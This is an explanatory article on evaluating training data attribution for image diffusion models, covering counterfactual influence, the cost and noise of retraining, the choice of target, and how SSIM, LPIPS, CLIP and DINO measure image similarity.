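# Evaluating training data attribution without ground truth: image similarity metrics as proxies for influence

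## Training data attribution and the two uses of image similarity

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by how much it contributed to a particular output. For an image generator, the output is a generated picture, and the examples are the pictures, usually captioned, that the model learned from. Researchers first worked on the problem for classifiers, which label images. It became harder and more contentious with diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion and many of its rivals. Developers train these models on enormous collections of other people's work, but most of the output doesn't match any single picture in the collection.

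Nobody has a list of the training images that truly influenced a generated image. Measuring how similar two images are is easy, so researchers use similarity both to guess which training images mattered and to check those guesses.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training begins by spoiling pictures. The training program takes a picture, draws a grid of random values (Gaussian noise) and mixes the two:

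noisy image = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a sets how much of the picture remains at each noise level. It falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over a series of levels, typically 1,000, so the last level is almost pure noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and, in a text-to-image model, the caption, and estimates the noise that was added. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. Training reduces the loss across the training set through hundreds of thousands of small adjustments to the network's parameters. Stable Diffusion and similar systems apply the same procedure to a compressed version of each picture, which saves computation.

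To generate a picture, the program starts with a grid of pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and these two steps repeat until a clean picture is left. The starting noise comes from a seed, a number that fixes the computer's random draws, so anyone with the model and the seed can start again from the same noise. If there is a prompt, the program feeds it to the network at every step.

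In *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), Lai, Song and colleagues describe generation as a gradual transformation in which coarse structure comes first and fine detail later. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) measured this for one picture of a horse in *The Journey, Not the Destination*. They stopped a small model at different steps, let it finish many times from each one, and counted how often a classifier labelled the result a horse. The steps count down from 1,000 to 0, and the share labelled a horse rose steeply between about step 650 and step 500. The picture could still have become something else before that stretch, but afterwards only details such as the horse's colour could change.

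The starting noise strongly influences the image a diffusion model generates. Georgiev and colleagues report that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to produce similar images from the same seed, a property now known as seed consistency. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed a random 40 per cent of a training set, retrained from scratch, and still got images strikingly close to the originals. So if an image generated from the same seed changes a lot after particular training images are deleted, the deletion is a plausible reason.

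### What it means for a training image to matter

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 street photographs and prompts it for a red bus on a wet street. The generated picture shows a double-decker from the front left, with its headlights on and a row of shop fronts behind it. The developer wants to know which of the 100,000 photographs are responsible for this picture, which is called the query image.

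Most of the field answers with a counterfactual. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, call a set of training images influential for an output if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer reproduce that output. Counterfactual influence is the change in the output that would follow from such a removal. For a single photograph i, it comes down to a subtraction:

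influence of i = V(model trained without i) − V(model trained on everything)

Here V is any number that describes how the model handles the query image, such as its loss on the bus picture. If the loss goes up when the model is retrained without photograph i, the photograph was helping. Retraining takes too much compute to repeat 100,000 times, so every practical method estimates the effect of removing a photograph.

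Under this definition, a group of images can have a lot of influence even if each image has almost none. Suppose one photographer contributed twelve nearly identical frames of the same bus. Deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, because eleven remain, but deleting all twelve might change the picture a great deal. Wang and colleagues concede that their own method and those they compare it with score images one at a time and can miss such interactions. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) instead consider how the model would treat the picture if a whole group of images, such as those in a particular artistic style, had been absent from training.

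Influence can also be negative. Georgiev and colleagues found training images that steer the generation process away from the final image, and some of those that do so late in the process look a lot like the final image.

Training images can also differ in what they contribute. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, give the example of a generated watercolour of a dog, where one training image may support the dog and another the watercolour style. In the street example, some photographs may account for the shape of the bus, and others, which need not contain a bus, for the shine on the asphalt.

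### Three families of methods

Similarity search ranks the training images by their resemblance to the query image. A separate network, such as CLIP, trained to match images with captions, or DINO, trained on images alone, turns each image into a list of numbers. The training images whose lists are closest to the query's rank highest. The search doesn't use the generator, so if two different models trained on the same photographs generated the same image of a bus, it would return the same ranking for both.

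Gradient-based methods such as D-TRAK and DAS use the generative model itself. They compute the direction in which each training image pushes the model's parameters, and use this gradient to estimate which image, if removed from the training set, would most change the model's behaviour on the query image.

Unlearning-based methods make the model forget the generated bus instead of a training photograph, then look for the training photographs that it represents worse than before. This takes one round of forgetting per query image, whereas the direct approach would take one per training photograph.

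Similarity search is fast and intuitively appealing. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) explains the intuition that a generated image close to a training image is more likely to have been influenced by it. The paper also gives the objection that CLIP was trained for a different task, and that "assessing visual similarity is not equivalent to attributing data influence".

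### Finding sources and judging methods

Image similarity can be used to find the sources of a generated image by comparing that image, the query, with training images. In similarity search, the similarity score is itself the attribution score. With gradient-based and unlearning-based methods, similarity is used more informally. Researchers show the top-ranked training images next to the query, and a visible match counts as support for the method. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 with queries that included a generated bus. Several methods returned visually similar training images, and they noted that their own method better matched the buses' poses. They then retrained models without the selected images to test whether those images were influential. Georgiev and colleagues call this kind of visual inspection a common heuristic and warn that it is not always reliable.

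Similarity can also serve to judge a method, whatever the method is. The comparison is then between two generated pictures, in what one may call a regeneration test. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, run it in four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data and generate the query images.
2. Let the attribution method score the training images, and remove those it ranks highest.
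3. Retrain the model from scratch on what is left.
4. Generate again from the same starting noise.

They then measure how close each new picture is to its original, using four metrics: SSIM, which compares small windows of two aligned images; LPIPS, a distance tuned to human judgement; SSCD, which was built to recognise edited copies; and CLIP again. Because any retraining shifts the picture slightly, they also retrain after removing images at random and use the result as a baseline.

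Similarity scores have opposite interpretations in the two uses. In a search, a high score counts in favour of a training photograph as a source of the generated picture. A regeneration test checks whether the picture changes once its supposed sources are removed, so a low score counts in favour of the attribution method.

The two uses also compare different kinds of image pairs. Two images generated from the same noise often share a layout, so they can sensibly be compared window by window, as SSIM does. A generated bus and a photograph that helped produce it may share no layout. Wang and colleagues mention that training included random mirror flips, so a bus facing left can owe its pose to photographs of buses facing right. A measure can therefore suit one use and be useless for the other. Liu and colleagues use CLIP for both, as a search method under test and as one of the four metrics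 for evaluating results. CLIP could be good at detecting that a bus has turned into a van and still be poor at finding influential photographs, so success at the first is no reason to think that the photograph it rates most similar to the bus helped to produce it.

The street example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose that 6,000 of the 100,000 photographs show red double-deckers. Similarity search returns the 500 closest, all of which look right, and the developer deletes them and retrains. The remaining 5,500 contain much the same information, so the model draws much the same bus from the same noise, perhaps with a different advertisement on its side. The method did very well on resemblance to the query image but hardly better than chance in the regeneration test.

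Now suppose a gradient-based method chooses 500 photographs. Some show buses, but there are also delivery vans seen from the front left, rows of shops, and many wet roads at night. Anyone looking through them would doubt the selection. But if removing them from the training data makes the model generate a white van on a dry road from the same noise, the selection contained the images that influenced the original output.

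The two results could also have agreed. If the collection had contained only forty red buses, the look-alikes might well have been the causes, and deleting them might have destroyed the picture. A look-alike's influence depends on what else is in the training set, which a comparison between two images leaves out.

Liu and colleagues report a milder version of this in a real model trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For one generated car, CLIP and DINO search returned mostly cars, while D-TRAK's top results also included boats, aircraft and a dog. D-TRAK does worse on visual similarity alone, but it did better in the regeneration tests on this dataset, with an average AUC of 0.671 against 0.613 for CLIP search and 0.631 for DINO search. AUC is the probability that an image regenerated after removing random training images stays closer to its original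 than one regenerated after removing the images the method selected, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

This is suggestive but not strong evidence. The AUCs average over 120 generated pictures, and nobody tested that car on its own, so the dog may have been a mistake in an otherwise useful ranking. The lead over DINO is also about as large as the uncertainty in the figures. Liu and colleagues draw a more secure conclusion from the pictures themselves. Plausible top matches alone cannot show that a method has traced what the generator did, because CLIP and DINO produce them without any access to the generator.

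### Who wants an attribution

Researchers use attribution to understand and repair models. Georgiev and colleagues list debugging, finding mislabelled or poisoned data, choosing better training sets, and detecting leaks of private images. Most of these tasks end with deleting training data, and only counterfactual influence is useful for deciding what to delete. An engineer who wants a model to stop generating something gains nothing from a list of similar images whose removal doesn't change the output.

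Rights holders have a different interest in attribution. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos, Troumpoukis and colleagues, 2025) lists copyright analysis and dataset transparency among the purposes of attribution. If a photographer finds a generated bus that looks like their own photograph, the resemblance is a sensible place to start asking questions, but it does not settle whether the model would have generated the same bus without the photograph. Near-copies are the exception. Wang and colleagues (2023) treat them as a special case in which nearly all the influence belongs to a single training image.

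People who design payment schemes need the most from attribution, because they have to turn scores into money. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that attribution could inform a way of compensating those who supply training data, and Serrà and colleagues point to royalties for generated music. Who gets paid depends on which score the scheme uses. In the street example, a scheme based on resemblance pays the owners of the 500 red bus photos, while one based on counterfactual influence pays part of the money to people who photographed vans and wet roads. Liu and colleagues write that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation, and that anyone who relies on them should also look at independent evidence.

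## Why the accuracy of an attribution cannot be measured directly

An attribution score would be stronger evidence if researchers could check it against the influence it is meant to estimate. Under the counterfactual definition, they could in principle retrain the model without each photograph in turn and compare the true influences with any method's scores. This check faces four obstacles: the computation required for retraining, the joint effects of images, the randomness of training, and the choice of which change in the model to record.

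### The cost of retraining

Serrà and colleagues report that training one of their diffusion models takes one to two days on a single Nvidia H100, a high-end data-centre chip. Training takes one day on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels. Measuring the influence of each CIFAR-10 image separately would require 50,000 retrainings, which would take about 137 years on one chip. For MS-COCO, a collection of roughly 100,000 captioned photographs that they shrink to 64 pixels, each training run takes two days, so the retrainings would take nearly 550 years.

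A rich laboratory with 1,000 chips could finish the CIFAR-10 job in fifty days. It would need to do this only once, because the same 50,000 retrained models would show each photograph's effect on any picture the original model generates. But the result would describe only one small model, which generates images the size of a desktop icon. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey by Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd, points out that few organisations outside industry can afford to train a leading model even once. Even the largest developers could not train another one for every example in a modern dataset.

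### Images that matter together

Even if the laboratory retrains the model without each photograph in turn, it learns only the effect of deleting each one alone, which is not enough to work out the effect of deleting several. The twelve near-identical frames of a bus are one example. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give another, in which two neighbouring points hold a classifier's boundary in place and the boundary moves much only if both are removed. In both cases, single deletions show almost no influence.

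Single deletions can also overstate influence. Suppose the watercolour of a dog depends on one training image for the dog and another for the style, and deleting either one ruins the picture. Each image then gets credit for the whole picture, and the two influences add up to twice the effect of deleting both. If a payment were divided according to single deletions, the shares could add up to more or less than the total.

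To capture joint effects, the laboratory would have to delete sets of images. Wang and colleagues describe what they would do with unlimited computing power: try every possible set of K images, retrain without each one, and call the set whose removal causes the most forgetting the most influential. The number of sets of size k that can be drawn from n images is

n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

A toy collection of 100 images contains about 17 trillion different sets of ten. CIFAR-10 contains 1.25 billion different pairs, and retraining without each pair would take one chip 3.4 million years. Serrà and colleagues delete 2 per cent of the training set for each generated picture, which is 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. The number of possible sets of that size has more than 2,100 digits.

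Fixing the groups in advance makes the count manageable. Murata and colleagues divide CIFAR-10 into its ten classes of 5,000 images and retrain without each class in turn, so they can compare their estimates with a counterfactual they have observed. This reference is coarse, because it can show how much the horse class contributed to a picture but not which horse images did. A group's influence also depends on which images it contains, so when Murata and colleagues moved 5 per cent of each class into other classes to imitate labelling errors, they had to retrain the reference models.

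### The same deletion, different results

Training starts from random parameters and goes through the images in random order. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different models, and a photograph's influence can differ between them.

K and Søgaard measured how much leave-one-out influence varies between training runs. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 examples, and computed the true leave-one-out influence of each example on 200 test images. They used the same starting parameters before and after each deletion, so that each influence reflected the deletion rather than a change in starting parameters. They then repeated this from other starting parameters. The correlation between the sets of influences averaged 0.043, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 19 per cent of the most influential tenth of examples in one run were also in the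 most influential tenth in another, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. When only the order of the data differed between runs, the correlation was no higher than 0.112.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of deleting a training image stands out from this noise. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with ten runs for each deletion and five snapshots from late in each run. For every pair of training and test images, they computed a p-value, the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the deletion did nothing. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, but the average was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. When all runs shared the same starting parameters and only the batches varied, the averages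 fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so most of the noise came from the starting parameters. Bigger networks were also noisier, and adding a third layer to the two-layer network raised the average for the digits from 0.025 to 0.370.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that considering only the existing model that produced the query image, and ignoring other training runs, removes only half of the uncertainty. The model that would have existed without the photograph is still uncertain, because training on the reduced data could have produced many different models.

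The natural response is to treat influence as a property of all the runs together. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, do this formally. They regard each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, which the dataset determines. The influence of example i is then

influence of i = Δ(results of training on everything, results of training without i)

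where each set of results is the distribution, over runs, of some measurement such as the loss on the query image, and Δ is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The obvious choice for Δ is the difference between the averages. Another is the change in variance, which shows whether the deletion makes the runs agree more or less. A third is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other.

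These choices can identify different examples as the most influential. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that deleting data point 30 moved the average prediction the most. Deleting point 31 moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions differ sharply from one another, and point 31 was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. For the generated bus, a similar example would be a photograph whose removal made some retrained models represent the bus better and others worse. Its average influence could be close to zero even though it strongly affected the outcome of any single run.

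K and Søgaard conclude from the instability that leave-one-out influence should not serve as a gold standard. Mlodozeniec and colleagues disagree, calling it "not broken, just noisy". They think a method should aim to predict the distribution of retrained models, so a low correlation with a single retraining is not evidence that it has failed. That seems right as a definition, but it means that measuring the true influence takes far more computation. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, the number of models needed to estimate one example's influence to within an error of σ grows at least as fast as 1/σ², so cutting the error to a tenth takes at least a hundred times as many models. If the CIFAR-10 laboratory ran each deletion 100 times, its 137 years would become 13,700.

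*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates the variance that training noise adds to the linear datamodeling score and corrects for it. This score summarizes how well a method predicts the effects of random deletions. On one image classifier and two language models, the correction gave the usual five-seed version of the score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Comparing methods therefore takes less computation, but the correction does not produce a list of true influences.

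These studies of noise used classifiers, language models and small regression problems. Diffusion models may be less noisy, because seed consistency reduces the random variation that could hide the effect of a deletion. But that effect is probably smaller too. If a generated picture changes little when a random 40 per cent of the training set is removed, the loss of one ordinary photograph in 50,000 should be very hard to detect.

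A method can give the same ranking every time and still be wrong. Grad-Cos, a simple method, scores a training example by the angle between its gradient and the test image's. In K and Søgaard's experiment, its scores correlated at 0.955 across starting points, while the true influences correlated at 0.043. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same mismatch and called the method overconfident. K and Søgaard also found that the most stable methods were the worst at detecting deliberately poisoned training data. Retraining the generator cannot change the rankings from similarity search, which doesn't use the generator, so their stability is not evidence that they are correct.

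### Influence on what?

Even if a laboratory could retrain a model without limit and get perfectly repeatable results, it would still have to choose which change in the model to record. Deleting a photograph from the training data might raise the model's loss on a generated picture of a bus, make the model less likely to generate that picture, shift the picture's pixels, or turn the bus into a tram. The same photograph may have a large effect on one of these and little effect on another.

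Influence functions, a classical tool from statistics that many gradient-based methods build on, make the choice explicit. They estimate the effect of deleting training image i on a measurement m without retraining:

change in m ≈ (1/N) × (gradient of m) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on i)

N is the number of training images, and H describes the curvature of the training loss around the trained model. The last two factors estimate how the model's parameters would change if the image were removed from the training set, and the gradient of m converts that change into a change in m. The formula works for any smooth m, but it doesn't determine which m is right.

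In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) consider the most natural m for a generated image to be the probability that the model generates it. In a copyright dispute, for example, one might ask whether removing certain works from the training data would make the image much less likely. But diffusion models were designed for easy sampling, and their probabilities are hard to compute and harder to differentiate. The researchers therefore try substitutes: the training loss on the image, the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps that led to it, and a lower bound on the image's log-probability.

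The substitutes gave unexpected results. The formula predicted changes in the lower bound after retraining better when it used the training loss than when it used the lower bound itself. Both quantities add up the same errors at different noise levels and differ only in the weights, and errors at high noise levels often predicted changes at low noise levels better than the low-noise errors did. The formula also predicted too often that deleting a group of training images would lower the loss on the generated image, when most deletions raised it.

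The probability of a generated image turned out to be a poor quantity to attribute, because with a large enough training set its logarithm stayed almost constant whichever random half of the data was missing. Yet when the researchers deleted the 2 or 10 per cent of images that their method ranked highest, the loss on the generated images rose by more than it did with competing methods. They conclude that influence functions can find important images but cannot accurately predict the size of the change from removing them, especially for the measurements closest to probability. They call for better substitutes for probability and better approximations for uses that need accurate numbers, such as copyright cases.

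Liu and colleagues object to using loss as the target because it can change without changing the generated image. Their target is instead the average squared difference between the outputs of the original and retrained networks on noisy versions of the query image. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly computes a training image's effect on the score function, which guides denoising, and on the generated samples, rather than on the model's weights.

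Liu and colleagues also tested how much the target matters by changing only the quantity whose gradient their method takes. With the summed output of the network, the method reached an average AUC of 0.835 in regeneration tests on CIFAR-10. With the training loss it reached 0.757, a drop of nearly three times the standard error of the first figure. The choice of target therefore changed which images the method selected, by enough to affect the test results. A regeneration test measures the output, so it favours methods that aim at the output, and a test based on loss might have favoured the other version. The result therefore doesn't establish that output is the true target. Because the squared difference is never negative, an image that pushed the model away from the final picture can also score as highly as one that supported it.

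The effect also occurs with text. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) applied one gradient-similarity method to a language model and varied the behaviour the method had to explain. When that behaviour was the loss on the model's whole response, the method was slightly worse than random at finding the intended training examples, with a precision-recall score of 0.095 against 0.105 for random. The method scored 0.296 when the behaviour was the margin by which the model preferred its answer.

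Comparing finished pictures also requires choosing how to measure the difference between them. Wang and colleagues write that any distance function can be used to compare the original and regenerated images, and give pixel-by-pixel difference and CLIP as examples. If a deletion moves the bus half a metre to the left, many pixels change even though the subject is the same. If it replaces the number on the front of the bus, few pixels change, but a bus company might consider the number the most important part of the picture.

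### Absolute and relative accuracy

Absolute accuracy is how close a method's scores come to the true influences, while relative performance is whether the method beats another method, or a random selection, on the same test. Absolute accuracy cannot be measured without the list of true influences, which nobody has, but relative performance can be measured as long as every method faces the same conditions. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their paper's limitations, writing that the lack of ground truth "makes absolute performance assessment inherently approximate".

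A method can outperform the alternatives and still have poor absolute accuracy. One that finds 50 of the 500 most influential photographs beats a rival that finds 20, and both beat chance, but the better method still misses 90% of them. Similarly, an AUC of 0.9 shows a clear advantage over random removal, but it doesn't show that scores are proportional to influence, so a photograph with twice the score of another may not have contributed twice as much.

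Relative performance is enough for an engineer choosing between two methods for cleaning a training set. But a royalty scheme that divides money in proportion to attribution scores requires the scores to be accurate in absolute terms, which existing tests cannot establish.

### Is retraining a gold standard?

Some researchers are more confident in retraining. Wang and colleagues describe leave-k-out retraining as a "gold standard". They trained a new model from scratch for every query image and every method they tested, then measured how much the loss on the query image rose and how much the regenerated picture changed. Serrà and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "the only reliable way" to assess attribution in diffusion models.

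The case for deleting the top-ranked images and retraining the model is good. Retraining measures the counterfactual directly, whereas every test that uses less compute approximates it. The retraining test works for any method that can rank images, including similarity search, and does not assume that the influences of separate images add up. Deleting hundreds of images also has a much larger effect than deleting one, so K and Søgaard's evidence against leave-one-out does not fully apply. Redundant images are less of a problem too, provided the method has put all of them in the deleted set.

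Leave-k-out retraining shows whether removing one specific set of training images, and retraining in one specific way, changes a chosen measure of the model's behavior on one picture. If two methods each select 500 photographs, it also shows which selection had the larger effect. With several runs and a control that removes random photographs, researchers can be fairly sure that the difference is not due to chance.

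Retraining without a chosen set of photographs does not show that the set was the best one available, because nobody tried the others. If the picture stays the same, similar photographs left in the training set may have taken the place of the deleted ones, as with the 6,000 red double-deckers. If the picture changes, the test shows only the combined effect of the set. When deleting 500 photographs turned the red bus into a white van, all 500 may have contributed to the bus, or thirty may have contributed while the other 470 had no effect. To find out, the developer would have to retrain without smaller sets, and the number of those is again astronomical.

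## How SSIM, LPIPS, CLIP and SSCD measure similarity

Researchers developed all four metrics for purposes other than attribution, and each purpose requires a metric to respond to some differences between images and ignore others. For example, a copy detector has to ignore changes in colour, because someone who reposts a picture may have altered its colours.

### Pixel distance and SSIM

The simplest way to compare two images of the same size is to subtract one from the other. The mean squared error squares the difference between each pair of corresponding pixels and averages the results. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) showed in *Image Quality Assessment* how poorly this number can match what people see. They distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways and adjusted each distortion until the mean squared error was 210. One version differed only in overall brightness and still looked fine,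 while another was heavily blurred and a third had the coarse blocks of a strongly compressed JPEG.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, was designed to grade a damaged image against a perfect original. It assumes that human vision mainly extracts the structure of objects, which doesn't depend on the lighting, so it compares brightness, contrast and structure separately. In one example using an image of a boat, a copy with shifted brightness scored 0.99, a blurred copy 0.71 and a JPEG-compressed copy 0.69.

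The program slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels across both images and stops at every position. For each pair of windows, x and y, it computes the two mean brightnesses (μx and μy), the two variances (σx² and σy²) and the covariance (σxy). The covariance is high when the same pixels are bright in both windows. Pixels near the centre of the window count for more. Three factors follow from these numbers:

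brightness = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

contrast = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

structure = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

The constants stop the fractions from becoming unstable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat. For 8-bit images, whose pixels run from 0 to 255, the usual values are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5, with C₃ equal to half of C₂. Multiplying the three factors then gives a shorter formula:

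SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁) × (2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁) × (σx² + σy² + C₂)]

Suppose the two windows have mean brightnesses of 100 and 110, variances of 400 each, and a covariance of 300. The formula splits into a brightness part and a part for contrast and structure together:

(2 × 100 × 110 + 6.5) / (100² + 110² + 6.5) = 22,006.5 / 22,106.5 ≈ 0.995

(2 × 300 + 58.5) / (400 + 400 + 58.5) = 658.5 / 858.5 ≈ 0.767

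SSIM ≈ 0.995 × 0.767 ≈ 0.76

The two windows have equal contrast, so almost all of the reduction in SSIM comes from the difference in structure. The difference in brightness lowers the score by only half a per cent. The mean squared error of the same two windows is 400 + 400 − 2 × 300 + (110 − 100)² = 300, and the difference in brightness accounts for a third of it.

The SSIM score for the whole image is the average over all windows. It is 1 only if the images are identical, and it can fall below zero. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares the common implementations. They differ in their design choices, so two published SSIM scores are comparable only if the settings match.

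Wang, Bovik and colleagues tested SSIM by compressing 29 photographs to different degrees, which gave 344 test images, and asking viewers to rate their quality from bad to excellent. On every criterion, SSIM predicted the average ratings better than the three other measures tested, one of which was based on the mean squared error. The result applies to compression damage, which blurs details or breaks them into blocks but leaves every object in place.

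*Understanding SSIM* (2020) finds that the index exaggerates differences in dark areas. A black image and one with a brightness of 2 out of 255 look the same to most people, but their SSIM is only about 0.62. The index can also miss differences in colour, because the usual implementation first converts images to shades of grey. The paper shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99. If a generator repainted the red bus in a green with the same grey value, SSIM would hardly change. The paper also describes earlier work in which SSIM without its constants closely followed the mean squared error when both used the same windows, and it questions whether SSIM deserves its reputation as a model of human perception.

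SSIM also depends heavily on alignment. In an extreme case, shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel swaps its black and white pixels, so the covariance becomes as negative as it can be. SSIM falls from 1 to −0.996, although both images look like the same grey surface from a normal distance. The effect is weaker for railings, brickwork and foliage.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, measured how small shifts change similarity rankings on ordinary images. They recorded which of two distorted versions of a reference image each metric rated closer to the reference. Then they shifted both distorted versions sideways by one, two or three pixels and counted how often the ranking reversed. In images 256 pixels high, 3, 7 and 14 per cent of SSIM's rankings reversed. In images 64 pixels high, the figures were 13, 26 and 33 per cent, slightly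 higher than for plain pixel distance. In a separate test, people who knew that one of two pictures might have shifted still called the pair identical in 81 per cent of responses at one pixel, 56 per cent at two and 35 per cent at three.

Those people looked at 256-by-256-pixel patches. Three pixels is a much larger share of a 64-pixel image, and viewers might well notice it, so some of the reversals in small images may be reasonable. SSIM is also coarsest on small images. On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, a single window spans a third of the width.

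### LPIPS

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, started from an accident of computer vision. Researchers had noticed that the internal activity of networks trained to classify photographs was useful for comparing photographs as well, even though nobody had trained the networks for that. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested how well such comparisons agree with people and turned them into a distance. The computation has four steps:

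1. Feed both images through a trained classification network, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record the activity at several layers. Each layer produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers, one per channel. A channel responds to a particular feature, such as an edge or a texture.
2. Scale the list at each position to length 1, so that only the relative strength of the channels counts.
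3. Subtract the two images' lists at the same position, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, then square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in a layer, and add up the layers.

As a formula:

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers [1/(H × W)] × Σ over positions ‖w ⊙ (y − y₀)‖²

H and W are the height and width of the layer's grid, y and y₀ are the two images' scaled lists at one position, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its weight in w. The result is a distance, so identical images score 0 and higher scores mean less similar images, the reverse of SSIM.

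The channel weights in LPIPS come from human choices. Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 choices, each of which took about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, compression, flaws typical of neural networks, and the output of real programs that sharpen, colourise or enlarge pictures. In the simplest version of LPIPS, the classification network stays fixed and training adjusts only the channel weights so that the distances predict people's choices. AlexNet has 1,152 of these weights. They cannot be negative, and about half were zero after training.

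Averaged over six test sets, LPIPS with learned weights agreed with people's choices 69.2 to 70.0 per cent of the time, depending on the network. SSIM agreed 63.1 per cent of the time, no better than plain pixel distance at 63.2 per cent. The same networks without learned weights reached 67.0 to 68.9 per cent, so most of the improvement over SSIM comes from the networks and only a little from fitting weights to people's choices.

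People agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time, but a metric could score higher by always picking the version most people prefer. If four out of five people prefer the first version, a metric that picks it agrees with 80 per cent of them, while two people chosen at random agree with each other only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so SSIM is 13 points above chance and LPIPS about 20.

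LPIPS had a smaller lead over SSIM on the output of real programs, scoring 64.1 to 65.3 per cent against 59.8 for SSIM and 69.5 for people. On colourised photographs, SSIM scored 58.1 per cent, well below pixel distance at 63.5, which fits SSIM's weakness with colour.

Every choice in the data was between two versions of the same patch. Zhang, Isola and colleagues used small patches partly so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than what the picture showed. They note that people have several senses of similarity, so a red circle may resemble a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. Participants did not judge whether a bus is more like another bus from a different angle or a van from the same angle. The agreement figures are therefore good evidence that LPIPS can rank damage to an image, but they provide no evidence about how it ranks images with different content.

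LPIPS also compares the two images position by position, but it needs less exact alignment because the numbers in its deeper layers summarise larger areas of the image and change less after a small movement. In Ghildyal and Liu's test on images 256 pixels high, the standard AlexNet version reversed only 3 to 4 per cent of its rankings after shifts of one to three pixels, compared with 7 to 10 per cent in the smaller images. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) instead tested agreement with people's judgements of whether two patches looked the same. After a shift of two pixels, a multi-scale version of SSIM lost about 18 points of agreement, while LPIPS lost about 3 with its learned weights and 7 without them. Both tests used shifts far smaller than that of a bus moving by half its length.

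### CLIP and DINO

CLIP does not need the two images to be aligned. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) as a way to recognise things from a written description, without a fixed list of categories. They trained two networks together on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length.

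The training is contrastive, which means that it works by comparing right pairs with wrong ones. Each step takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. N of these combinations are right and the other N² − N are wrong. For each picture, the loss is

−log [exp(s(picture, its caption) / τ) / Σ over all captions exp(s(picture, caption) / τ)]

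Here s is the similarity of the two embeddings, and τ is a learned number that controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to any other. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way.

The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

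cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. To compare two pictures, researchers leave out the text network and take the cosine of the two picture embeddings. Each embedding is a single list for the whole picture, so the cosine doesn't compare matching positions in the two pictures.

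CLIP's training loss brings the embeddings of two pictures together only indirectly, when the pictures fit similar captions. "A red bus on a wet street" fits a bus facing left or right, seen close up or from a distance. Unless captions regularly mention such differences, the loss does little to preserve them in the embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues validated CLIP mainly on recognition. It correctly labelled 76.2 per cent of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, without having trained on the collection's labelled examples. This is strong evidence that the embedding records what a picture shows, but it does not establish how finely the embedding distinguishes two pictures of the same thing.

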